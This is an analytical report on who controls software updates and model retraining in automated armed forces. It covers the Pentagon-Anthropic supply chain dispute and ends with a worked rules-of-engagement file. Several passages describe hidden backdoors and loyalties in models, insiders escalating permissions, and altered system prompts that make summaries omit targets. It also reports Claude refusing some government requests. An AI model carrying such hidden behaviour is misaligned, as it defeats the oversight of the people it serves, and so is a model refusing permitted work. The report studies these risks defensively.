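# Control of Software Updates and Model Retraining in Automated Armed Forces

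## What directs an automated force

An automated force is a military force in which software, rather than people, carries out most tasks, including some uses of weapons. No country has one yet, but the United States is openly working towards something like it. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems through all the services (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

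The behavior of a machine in an automated force depends on the program code, AI model, settings and target lists stored in it. People frequently revise these to fix faults, add newly discovered threats or improve the model. Control of software updates and model retraining consists of the rules and procedures for who may make these changes, who must approve them, how they reach the machines, and how to check what a machine in the field is running.

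Control of updates and retraining matters because whoever can change an automated force's software may be able to direct the force without giving an order. They can change the outcome of any decision the force leaves to software, while the orders and the people entitled to give them stay the same. Whether they have the right to do so is a separate question. A force whose soldiers make every decision that matters has little to fear from such changes.

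### The layers that fix behaviour

Suppose a navy posts uncrewed armed boats at a harbour mouth with a standing order to keep hostile craft out. At least seven kinds of stored data determine how the boats respond to that order, and a change to any of them could change the response.

| Layer | What it is | What a change could do to the harbour boats |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that developers write | A boat that loses its radio link carries on patrolling, where it used to return to port |
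| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model responds | The camera model labels fishing boats as attack craft more often |
| Configuration file | Settings that a system reads when it starts or runs, and that change its behaviour without new code or weights | The distance at which an approaching vessel counts as a threat goes from 500 metres to 2,000 |
| Encoded rules of engagement | Orders stating when, where, against whom and with what a force may use force, in a form that software can apply | The step at which an operator must confirm before a boat fires disappears |
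| Threat and target library | Stored descriptions, such as radar signals or hull shapes, for comparison with what the sensors pick up | A neighbouring country's coastguard cutters move from neutral to hostile |
| System prompt | Standing text instructions that a language model receives before any user's request | The model that summarizes sensor reports for the duty officer leaves out a class of vessel |
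| Access permissions | Records of which people and programs may read, command or alter what | The harbour commander's account loses the power to call the boats back |

The layers differ in how easily a person can read a change. Anyone with access to the configuration file can see that 500 has become 2,000. Retraining means any further training that alters a model's weights, from a small adjustment to a full new run. It changes a vast quantity of numbers that mean nothing individually, so engineers have to test the model to find out the effect. Changes in different layers can also interact. Widening the threat distance and letting a boat fire without confirmation when an enemy jams its radio may each be sensible alone, but together they could lead a boat to shoot at a ferry two kilometres away.

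A library alone can greatly affect what a force does. The F-35 fighter uses mission data files that help its systems tell friend from foe (*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). One such file, for a squadron aboard the carrier Abraham Lincoln, included more than 100 intelligence changes, according to the military news release *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (DVIDS, 2024). An F-35 pilot may doubt what the display shows, but an uncrewed aircraft with the same file would have nobody on board to question it.

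### Two routes to the same machine

Under section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, the U.S. chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. A combatant command is a headquarters that has a broad, continuing mission and conducts operations with forces from several services. There are eleven, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Each has a four-star commander whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Section 164 gives that commander authoritative direction over "all aspects of military operations, joint training, and logistics".

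Software arrives by another route. The military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force) organize, train and equip the forces and manage the purchase of their systems, and the combatant commands operate with what they receive. A program manager runs the purchase and upkeep of each system. Under section 1732 of Title 10, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Portfolio Acquisition Executive*, the program manager reports to a portfolio acquisition executive, who leads a group of related programs and reports to the service acquisition executive. Section 1704 of the U.S. Code places the service acquisition executive under the Secretary of the military department. The suppliers are at the bottom of this line. They are the companies or foreign governments that build, train or maintain the system, and their engineers may well write the change.

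The two routes meet only at the Secretary of Defense. Below that level, section 1732 requires the portfolio acquisition executive to collaborate with operational users to get regular feedback, but does not require a combatant commander's approval for a change. The executive's staff may answer to a second superior only if the Secretary of the department authorizes it in writing. A combatant commander who objected to an update might cite section 164, under which commanders approve aspects of support that include "control of resources and equipment", but the section's list of command functions does not mention software.

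Congress had reasons for the split. The Congressional Research Service traces the present chain of command to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which followed the failed Operation Eagle Claw in Iran and the Marines' deployment to Beirut. Some observers had blamed confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge. The same reforms created service acquisition executives with authority over program managers, according to the Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2019). The arrangement works well enough for trucks and rifles, which make no decisions. But software that sorts vessels into hostile and neutral is both equipment and a standing instruction. The root of the problem is that a change to this software is handled as equipment but has the effect of an order, and the person responsible for the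 orders may have had no part in it.

A change on the acquisition route ordinarily has to pass several checks. Engineers draft it against the baseline, the approved and recorded version of every component of the system. A change-control board must approve it before release. A named official grants the system an authority to operate by formally accepting the security risk of running it on a military network. Under continuous authorization, a program may release updates without a new authority to operate each time, on condition of constant monitoring. Update signing attaches a cryptographic signature that lets a device check who released the update and whether anyone has altered it. The signature covers a hash, a short number computed from the file, which in practice changes if any part of the file changes. Once the update is in the field, attestation uses the device's hardware to produce signed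 evidence of which software and data the device has loaded.

Two rules can bind the people at these gates. Separation of duties divides a task so that no one can complete it alone. Two-person integrity requires two qualified people to be present for a sensitive act or to approve it beforehand.

The new command may bring the two routes together. Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", and an internal memo of 30 November 2026 instructed planners to confer with Congress on acquisition and service-like powers by the end of the year. If no legislation came, the Secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" (memo obtained by Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is unclear how far this will go. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project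 Agincourt*, most acquisition money and execution is likely to stay with the military departments, at least under the interim organization preparing the command. A full merger would remove the mismatch, but one headquarters would then control both the orders and the means of changing their effect.

### The argument in steps

1. An order has effect only through whatever interprets it and carries it out.
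2. In an automated force, software does most of that work, so the same order can produce different acts under different software.
3. A soldier who receives a changed instruction can question it, refuse it or report it. Software applies the changed instruction, subject only to checks that people have built into it, and people can change those checks too.
4. One update reaches every copy of the system that accepts it.
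5. Therefore control of updates can override control of orders, for whatever decisions the software makes.

The first step is true of every army, past or present, since officers and soldiers also interpret. The second is a matter of degree and must be applied function by function. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, point out that a system may be autonomous in particular functions but not as a whole. A patrol boat might steer itself entirely and still leave every shot to an operator. Control of updates would then give great power over where the boat goes and less over what it fires at.

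Steps three and four matter most. Under American military law, obedience is no defence for a soldier who carries out an order that a person of ordinary sense would know to be unlawful, so soldiers have a personal reason to scrutinise a strange order. Some will also tell others about it, which is one of the obstacles that writers on coups have studied. An AI model can also decline a request, and limits of this kind are behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude model, which The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* described. But a model's refusals come from its weights and system prompt, so someone able to change those may be able to remove the refusals.

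The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that the U.S. Air Force intends to fly alongside piloted fighters, illustrate the fourth step. The service hopes to field at least 1,000, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). If they all ran the same mission software, one release would change how they all behave. A plotter trying to redirect crewed aircraft would have to win over the crews.

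### Objections

The most natural reply is that people still assign the missions. When General Atomics' YFQ-42A, one of the two prototype aircraft, made its first semi-autonomous flight, a human operator on the ground sent it commands for more than four hours. Annett and Giordano would involve people in every system, with designers encoding the basic logic, commanders setting the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field able to override the system. Lindsay makes a broader version of the reply in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, arguing that automation rarely just replaces people, because it creates new work for them around the machine. He cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence project. Parnas noted that programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to modify software,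 and that debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

All this is right about present practice, and it weakens the conclusion wherever a person sees each decision before it takes effect. But assigning a mission is giving an order, so the first step of the argument still applies. An officer who sends boats to stop hostile craft relies on the library to identify which craft are hostile. An override helps only if the supervisor notices the deviation in time, and the supervisor's screen may depend on the same software. The people Lindsay finds around the machine are largely those who maintain its software, so adding more of them increases both the human judgement in the system and the number of people with access to the updates.

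Legal authority determines whom people ought to obey and who answers afterwards, but the boat acts on the target library it has loaded. Lawyers may object that command is an office, not a technical ability. A programmer who slips a false entry into the library does not become the commander and can be punished under the law. This is all consistent with the boat acting on the false entry. The objection matters in practice when a change needs many people to carry it out, because each of them can ask whether it is lawful and decline to load it.

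Others doubt that updates could serve that purpose, since updates are slow, visible and reversible. An F-35 mission data file typically takes three months to produce, according to Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025), and many people handle it during that time. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

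Each part of this objection is weaker than it used to be. Preparing a file takes three months, but installing it can be much faster. On 24 February 2026 the other prototype aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew under Shield AI's mission software and then, without landing, under Anduril's own, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Visibility is also partial, since everyone may know that an update with a hundred changes went out, but few will know what a particular change does. Reversing an update requires somebody to notice the fault, hold the earlier version and have the right to reinstall it, and it can't undo a strike that has already happened. An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, urges the government to secure by contract the power to stop a system, freeze an approved version or return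 to an earlier one, which suggests that buyers can't take those powers for granted.

The objection from physical custody and mixed fleets is harder to answer. Soldiers hold the machines and can switch them off, and a machine that never connects to a network takes no update until someone brings it one. Fleets also differ, so an attacker facing many different systems has to get through many different approvals. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the planners of the new command want each theatre to "build its own mix" of systems. Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* describes an F-35 mission data file that Italy produced on its own.

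These limits are real, and a force could deliberately strengthen them, but the trend in software is partly weakening them. The Air Force has "decoupled" the mission software of its uncrewed jets from the airframe, using a common architecture that lets it put the best algorithms on any compliant aircraft, whoever built it. A fleet of different aircraft types may therefore run a single model or target library. Custody has a similar weakness, because a soldier standing beside a machine cannot see which model weights it has loaded.

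### What makes the claim stronger or weaker

Concealment probably matters most, because a supervisor's override, a court-martial, a rollback and a soldier switching the system off all depend on someone noticing a problem. A crude change that sends boats in the wrong direction will be noticed within hours. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a fixed trigger sets off, could go unnoticed through months of ordinary service. So could a hidden loyalty, a trained disposition to serve a particular person or group covertly while appearing to work normally.

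A force that can install an update in minutes leaves little time for review, but it can also withdraw a bad update in minutes once it identifies it. In a uniform fleet, a single change can affect every machine, but inspectors have only one baseline to check. On balance, speed and uniformity seem to favour whoever acts first, because an attacker needs only one release to spread a hostile change, and the defenders have to find it before they can quickly withdraw it.

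Software can direct a force only as far as the force is automated, and at present automation is fairly limited. Its extent is hard to describe because, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but a remote strike is not necessarily an automated one, and a remotely piloted drone still has a person who can question an instruction. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that the Air Force's uncrewed jets first flew in formation only in the autumn of 2026, under Shield AI's software. Anduril speaks of a real operational capability by the end of the decade.

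Planned spending suggests that the limit will rise. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group for the 2027 fiscal year, up from the $225 million the group started with, according to The Cipher Brief. The money has only been requested, and hardware faults and supply shortages delayed an earlier American programme to field large numbers of attack drones.

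## Finding out who can change a fielded system

A force that wants to control changes to its systems must first find out who can make them. It needs an inventory of change authority, which is a list of everyone whose changes the machines would accept, whether or not those people are authorized to make them. The organization chart is a poor guide because it shows the program manager and the change-control board but probably omits the supplier's engineer who kept a login after the last repair, or the technician who has learned to edit a settings file from a laptop.

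For each layer, staff record who can change it, who can block a change, how many machines a change reaches, how soon it takes effect, who would notice it and who can reverse it. In an invented example, a fleet of 240 armed drones is split equally among three field units. One supplier builds the drones and trains the model that recognizes vehicles, and one program office buys and maintains the drones. Each unit's command post uses a language model, which the supplier runs on its own servers, to summarize what the drones see.

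| Layer | Who can write | Who can block | Reach | Takes effect | Who would notice | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Supplier's engineers | Program office, which releases each version | 240 drones | Within 30 days, at maintenance | Program office's testers, if they test the affected function | Program office, from its stored copy |
| Weights | Supplier's training team | Program office | 240 drones | Within 30 days, at maintenance | Possibly nobody, until a drone misidentifies something | Program office can reinstall old weights; only the supplier can retrain |
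| Configuration file | Program office; each unit's technicians | Unit commander, for that unit's drones | 80 or 240 drones | At the next start | Anyone who opens the file | Unit technicians |
| Encoded rules of engagement | Program office | Unit commander, by grounding the drones | 240 drones | At the next start | Operators, if a confirmation step disappears | Program office |
| Threat and target library | Program office's data team | Unit commander, by refusing to load it | 240 drones | On the next mission | Operators who doubt a label | Unit technicians, who keep the previous file |
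| System prompt | Supplier | Nobody | 3 command posts | At once | Possibly nobody | Supplier |
| Access permissions | Two program office administrators; one supplier support account | Nobody | 240 drones, 3 command posts | At once | Whoever loses access | Either administrator, unless locked out |

The supplier's engineers can reach the drones only through the program office, so the code and weights look fairly well guarded. The system prompt looks less well guarded, because the supplier could use it to tell the summarizing model to leave out a class of vehicle. All three command posts would then get the altered summaries at once, without anyone in the force having agreed to the change.

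The support account is worse because its holder can change permissions, and so could grant itself the right to edit the configuration files, the rules of engagement and the target library. The supplier therefore belongs in those three rows as well, though the first draft of the table leaves it out. Staff should check what other rights everyone listed in the permissions row could grant themselves.

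The permission records on the machines will supply most of a first draft, and interviews may reveal what they miss, such as shared passwords. Staff should then test the draft. They can take one drone out of service, try to install a harmless marked file from each account, and see whether the drone accepts it, how long it takes and whether anyone reports it. The column on who would notice needs this test most, since people tend to assume they would spot a bad change in their own system.

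The power to block an update can also do harm, because a commander who can refuse a new target library might refuse one that takes a hospital off the target list. The inventory needs updating whenever somebody changes jobs or signs a new contract. Few people should have all of it, because an enemy could use it to choose whom to bribe.

A government will find the supplier's entries the hardest to check, because the company holds most of the evidence. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the fullest public test of such entries, because both sides had to put their claims on record in two lawsuits.

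### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, from March 2025, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026 the terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

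In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law does not address.

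The Pentagon objected to a company constraining it "beyond what is in the law", and held that a supplier must not enter the chain of command. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company until 27 February to accept the clause. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, but accepted in the same statement that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

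The formal designation came on 3 March under two statutes. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), it allows the Secretary to exclude a company from sensitive systems, and officials normally reserve it for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

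Lin found almost nothing in the government's record to support the technical claims. After Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type into it. The deployed weights are static, so they do not degrade on their own. Anthropic cannot patch them like ordinary software and has to train a new model that replaces the old one entirely. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before it enters service, without Anthropic's supervision. The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

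By the time Lin ruled, on 27 August 2026, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic kept access to deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

Michael said in a later declaration that the claim about the decision chain referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the decision chain beyond the usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is right, an officer who wanted an exception during an operation would have needed Anthropic's permission, which would have given the company a role in the decision even with no means of stopping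 the software. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The record does not show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

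On 25 September 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation under the other statute, Section 4713 of Title 41, by two votes to one. The section refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, within the word's plain meaning, by training it not to perform certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him, but did not think the statute required a bad motive.

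In this case, the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, a problem Anthropic later resolved. Those requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

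Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. PJ Media reports that she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. According to the case summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statutory definition. This is probably a slip, since it is hard to reconcile with the rest of what she said. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried at the same hearing that the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, called it "a fundamental black box".

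On 13 October Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the panel or the full court, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A Ninth Circuit case over the California ruling was also open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026,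 *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

### Altering, shaping and withholding

The two courts disagreed about Anthropic's legal position, but they barely disagreed about what the company can do to the software. Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating three powers as one: altering a deployed copy, shaping the next version, and withholding it.

Anthropic cannot alter copies of Claude Gov that are already running in the field, and by the end of the litigation no one was claiming in either court that it could. An inventory of who can change the deployed weights would therefore not list Anthropic.

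Anthropic plainly has the power to shape the next version by deciding, through training, how it will behave. The company influences the version in service the same way, because that version still has the dispositions its training gave it. The Pentagon can test a new version and reject it, but that doesn't give it the ability to create a different one.

A supplier withholds a version when it refuses to deliver it, maintain it or license it for some purpose. Anthropic's two contractual limits are refusals to license. An officer who used Claude for a forbidden purpose would have broken the contract, but the software would still have run unless its training led it to refuse. If the contract forbids a use and the model also refuses it, lawyers can renegotiate the contract, but someone also has to retrain the model.

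An "any lawful use" clause therefore does less than either side's rhetoric suggests. It removes one form of withholding but does not address shaping, so a supplier could sign it and still deliver a model that declines lawful tasks, perhaps unintentionally. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicates that the agency suspected malice, but it apparently could not reverse the behaviour alone.

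The strongest part of the government's case concerns how suppliers shape their models. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) complains that Lin gave too little weight to "the operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who discovers a refusal mid-operation has a serious problem. But every supplier shapes its models, so excluding one company leaves the same uncertainty with the next. A declared limit is also easier to deal with than a hidden one, because testers know what to look for and planners can assign the task to something else.

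An inventory should list every company that trains a model for a force, because each can influence how that force behaves. Anthropic complains that the D.C. Circuit's reading reaches every contractor, which is close to a correct description of who belongs on the list. However, being listed is not evidence that a company is dangerous. Seventeen former national security officials warned in a brief supporting the petition that companies could not keep building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Suppliers may also start to keep quiet about what their models decline to do, which would make the inventory less accurate.

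### What a contract can secure

A buyer can reduce each of these powers by contract, at a price.

| Term | What the force gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | The supplier cannot alter or switch off the copy in service | Secure computers and staff to run them; one more place from which a spy could steal the weights |
| Right to freeze | An approved version stays until the force decides to replace it | Known faults stay as well, and the supplier will charge to support an old version |
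| Right to roll back | The force can reinstall an earlier version without asking | Storage, and repeated testing of old versions with newer code and data |
| Right to retrain | The force can shape the next version, or hire someone to do it | Training data, computing power and scarce engineers; the supplier may refuse to answer for the result |
| Escrow | A third party holds the weights, code and training materials, and releases them if the supplier fails or refuses to supply | Fees, regular trial rebuilds, and possible litigation over whether the condition for release has arisen |
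| Second supplier | The force can go elsewhere | Paying twice for integration and testing, and maintaining two baselines |

Custody of a model's weights addresses the risk of alteration, and it largely explains why Michael's claims about disabling Claude fared so badly in California. However, custody has to be complete. In the invented drone fleet, the program office holds the drones' weights but the supplier hosts the summarizing model, so the force would have to move that model to its own servers before a right to freeze it would mean much. If a contractor or cloud company holds the weights for the force, its administrators also go into the inventory.

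Rights to freeze and roll back are comparatively cheap, and a buyer should probably ask for them first. They protect the force from an unwanted new version but can't give it a better one. Rolling back also takes some organization, because a program that keeps three versions each of its code, weights and target library has 27 possible combinations, and testers are unlikely to have tried them all. Keeping three complete baselines, each tested as a set, avoids most of that work.

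Only the right to retrain gives the force a direct part in shaping how its systems behave. With it, the Pentagon could have tried to train out refusals itself, which is presumably why a company with Anthropic's views would be reluctant to sell that right. Retraining rights would also let engineers in the program office change how the force behaves, and they might be harder to refuse than an outside company. A buyer that acquires these rights therefore needs stronger checks on its own staff.

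Escrow and a second supplier are two ways to guard against withholding. If only the weights were in escrow, a force could keep running an ageing model but would need the training data and code to improve it. With a second supplier, a force can stop depending on the first, as long as the replacement is ready. Hegseth said in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, but replacing a model is itself a large change because the new one will behave differently in ways that nobody has yet found. The prototype aircraft that switched between two companies' mission software in flight suggests that a common interface can make the swap itself quick. Defence contractors sell products with Claude inside them, so a force could also buy from two companies and still depend on a single model supplier.

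### Foreign suppliers

When the supplier is foreign, its government may also have reasons to shape or withhold a version, and the buyer has little hope of enforcing a contract against that government in court. Lockheed Martin, an American company, builds the F-35, for example, and allied air forces depend on the American program for new versions of the aircraft's software. They have more control over the mission data files, as Italy's own file shows, but partner countries have written such files in laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, which gives the American government some power to interrupt the work.

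People in countries that buy the F-35 often argue about whether the United States has a "kill switch", meaning a way to alter or disable aircraft that another country already owns. Nobody has shown publicly that one exists, but withholding updates would have much of the same effect more slowly. A squadron that stopped receiving new mission data files could still fly, though its aircraft would gradually become worse at recognizing new radars and missiles. The buyer would have weeks or months to respond, unlike with a kill switch.

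Shaping is subtler. An American team writing a file for an ally has to decide which threats matter most and how to label the forces of third countries. An ally on bad terms with one of America's friends might well choose differently. If the ally cannot read the file, it may not notice the difference until an aircraft displays the wrong label.

A buyer that writes its own data files controls one layer but is not fully independent. Each file takes months to write and requires intelligence on foreign radars that smaller countries may have to get from the United States. Freezing the aircraft's operating software is even harder, because an old version may stop accepting new data files or exchanging information with allied aircraft. The target library is probably the best layer for most buyers to take over first, because their own analysts can learn to read it and it directly affects whom the aircraft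 treats as an enemy.

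## Turning rules of engagement into configuration files

Whoever encodes the rules of engagement makes many decisions that officers used to make on the spot. The rules were originally written for people, and parts of them are lost when they are converted into software.

### Rules written for people

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves standing rules of engagement for all forces. Commanders can request extra permissions for a particular operation, and each level of command can generally add restrictions before passing the rules down. A ship's captain then turns them into instructions for the people on watch. *Battle Orders*, a U.S. Navy training slide, prompts captains to decide how much latitude to give the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. It also recommends working out engagement criteria and responses beforehand. A companion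 slide, *Fighting Notebook*, suggests keeping a summary sheet of the rules with the orders.

A summary sheet of the rules of engagement already looks a little like a configuration file, but the officer reading it knows what the rules are for and may notice when they don't fit the situation.

Hostile intent is probably the hardest term to encode. American rules define it as the threat of imminent use of force, so it depends on what another crew is planning. The harbour boats' sensors can measure a vessel's speed and heading, but a fishing boat racing home ahead of a storm may look much like an attacker. Because an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard who could be killed, it can often wait for the other vessel to shoot first, which is far easier to detect than intent. But waiting won't protect people on a crowded pier behind the boat if the attacker is heading there.

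Proportionality in an attack means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate how many people are near a target, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan, which no sensor measures and which may change within the hour. Necessity in self-defence depends on whether something short of force would work. The boat may have no data about some alternatives, such as a nearby coastguard crew who could board the suspicious vessel.

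### From a sentence to a file

Suppose the written rule lets the harbour boats fire on hostile fast attack craft in the harbour approaches when necessary to protect the port, and requires them to keep civilian losses proportionate. Staff start by splitting the rule into conditions, permissions and reserved decisions. The conditions are that a vessel is in the approaches, is a fast attack craft and is hostile. The permissions are to warn, follow and fire. The reserved decisions, which stay with a person, include whether destroying a particular vessel would justify killing any civilians.

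Staff then match each condition to something a sensor can measure, and note how the match could go wrong. The area condition is easy to match because the boats know their own position and can measure the range and bearing of other vessels. For the target class, the boats rely on the camera model's score. No sensor can measure hostility directly, so staff need stand-ins, perhaps that the vessel has fired or that it is still approaching after two warnings. They should record that a crew with a broken radio would also meet the second test. A condition with no reasonable stand-in belongs with the reserved decisions.

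Every threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides (2004) on Patriot, the U.S. Army's air defence system, suggest that failing to launch at a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. On those figures alone, a crew should fire on quite weak evidence. But the calculation must also include how often each situation arises, and friendly aircraft may outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one.

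The file needs defaults for missing information, such as when a camera fails or a radio link is lost. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) proposes that in doubtful cases a weapon either request more input from an operator or end the engagement. The file also needs an order of precedence for rules that conflict, and the more restrictive rule is usually the safer choice. An expiry date means somebody has to reconsider a rule before it can outlast the reason for it.

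Testers then run the file against scenarios. A lawyer and an experienced operator should write down what the boats ought to do in each scenario before they see what the software does, because it is easy to justify an answer they have already seen. Most scenarios should involve ordinary traffic, such as ferries, anglers and the occasional yacht race, since that is most of what the boats will meet. Others should fall just on either side of each threshold.

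Finally, the lawyer and the commander sign the same version of the file, identified by its hash. A lawyer who approved only the written rule would not have considered whether two warnings are enough. Any later change to the file needs new approval. The signed record should also name the version of the camera model, because a score of 0.95 may mean something different after retraining. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal rules that computers can execute, would similarly tie a weapon's legal review to the registered state of its model.

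### A worked file

The finished file might look like this. Every figure in it, and in the calculation that follows, is invented.

```
rule:                   harbour-07, version 3
area:                   inside the buoy line, north entrance
target class:           fast attack craft
evidence of hostility:  has fired, or still closing after two warnings
identification:         model score of 0.95 or higher
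collateral limit:       no civilian vessel within 300 metres
operator:               may veto within 20 seconds
if data are missing:    hold fire and call the operator
if rules conflict:      the more restrictive rule applies
valid:                  1 June 06:00 to 15 June 06:00 UTC
approved by:            fleet commander; fleet legal adviser
```

The collateral limit identifies cases where proportionality is hardly in question because no civilian vessel is close. It does not encode the proportionality judgment itself, which a person makes in all other cases.

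Suppose 1,000 contacts enter the area during the fortnight and 950 are harmless. In testing, the model gave 0.5 per cent of harmless vessels a score of 0.95 or higher. If nothing else in the file stopped an engagement and the operator vetoed none, the boats would wrongly fire on about five vessels (950 × 0.005 = 4.75). If somebody then lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 and the false-identification rate rose to 4 per cent, the boats would wrongly fire on 38.

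Somebody might defend the change on the grounds that it stops more attackers. Suppose the model recognizes 45 of the 50 hostile craft at the higher threshold and 48 at the lower one. With the lower threshold, the force stops three more attackers but also fires on about 33 more harmless vessels. The wrongful share of all engagements rises from roughly a tenth to nearly half.

In practice, somebody would presumably stop the boats long before the 38th mistake. But a reviewer who sees the threshold change from 0.95 to 0.85 cannot tell from the file that errors will increase eightfold. A model's score is not the probability that it is right, and its error rate depends on the local traffic. The file should therefore list the measured false-identification rate and the test date beside the threshold.

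### Aegis and Patriot

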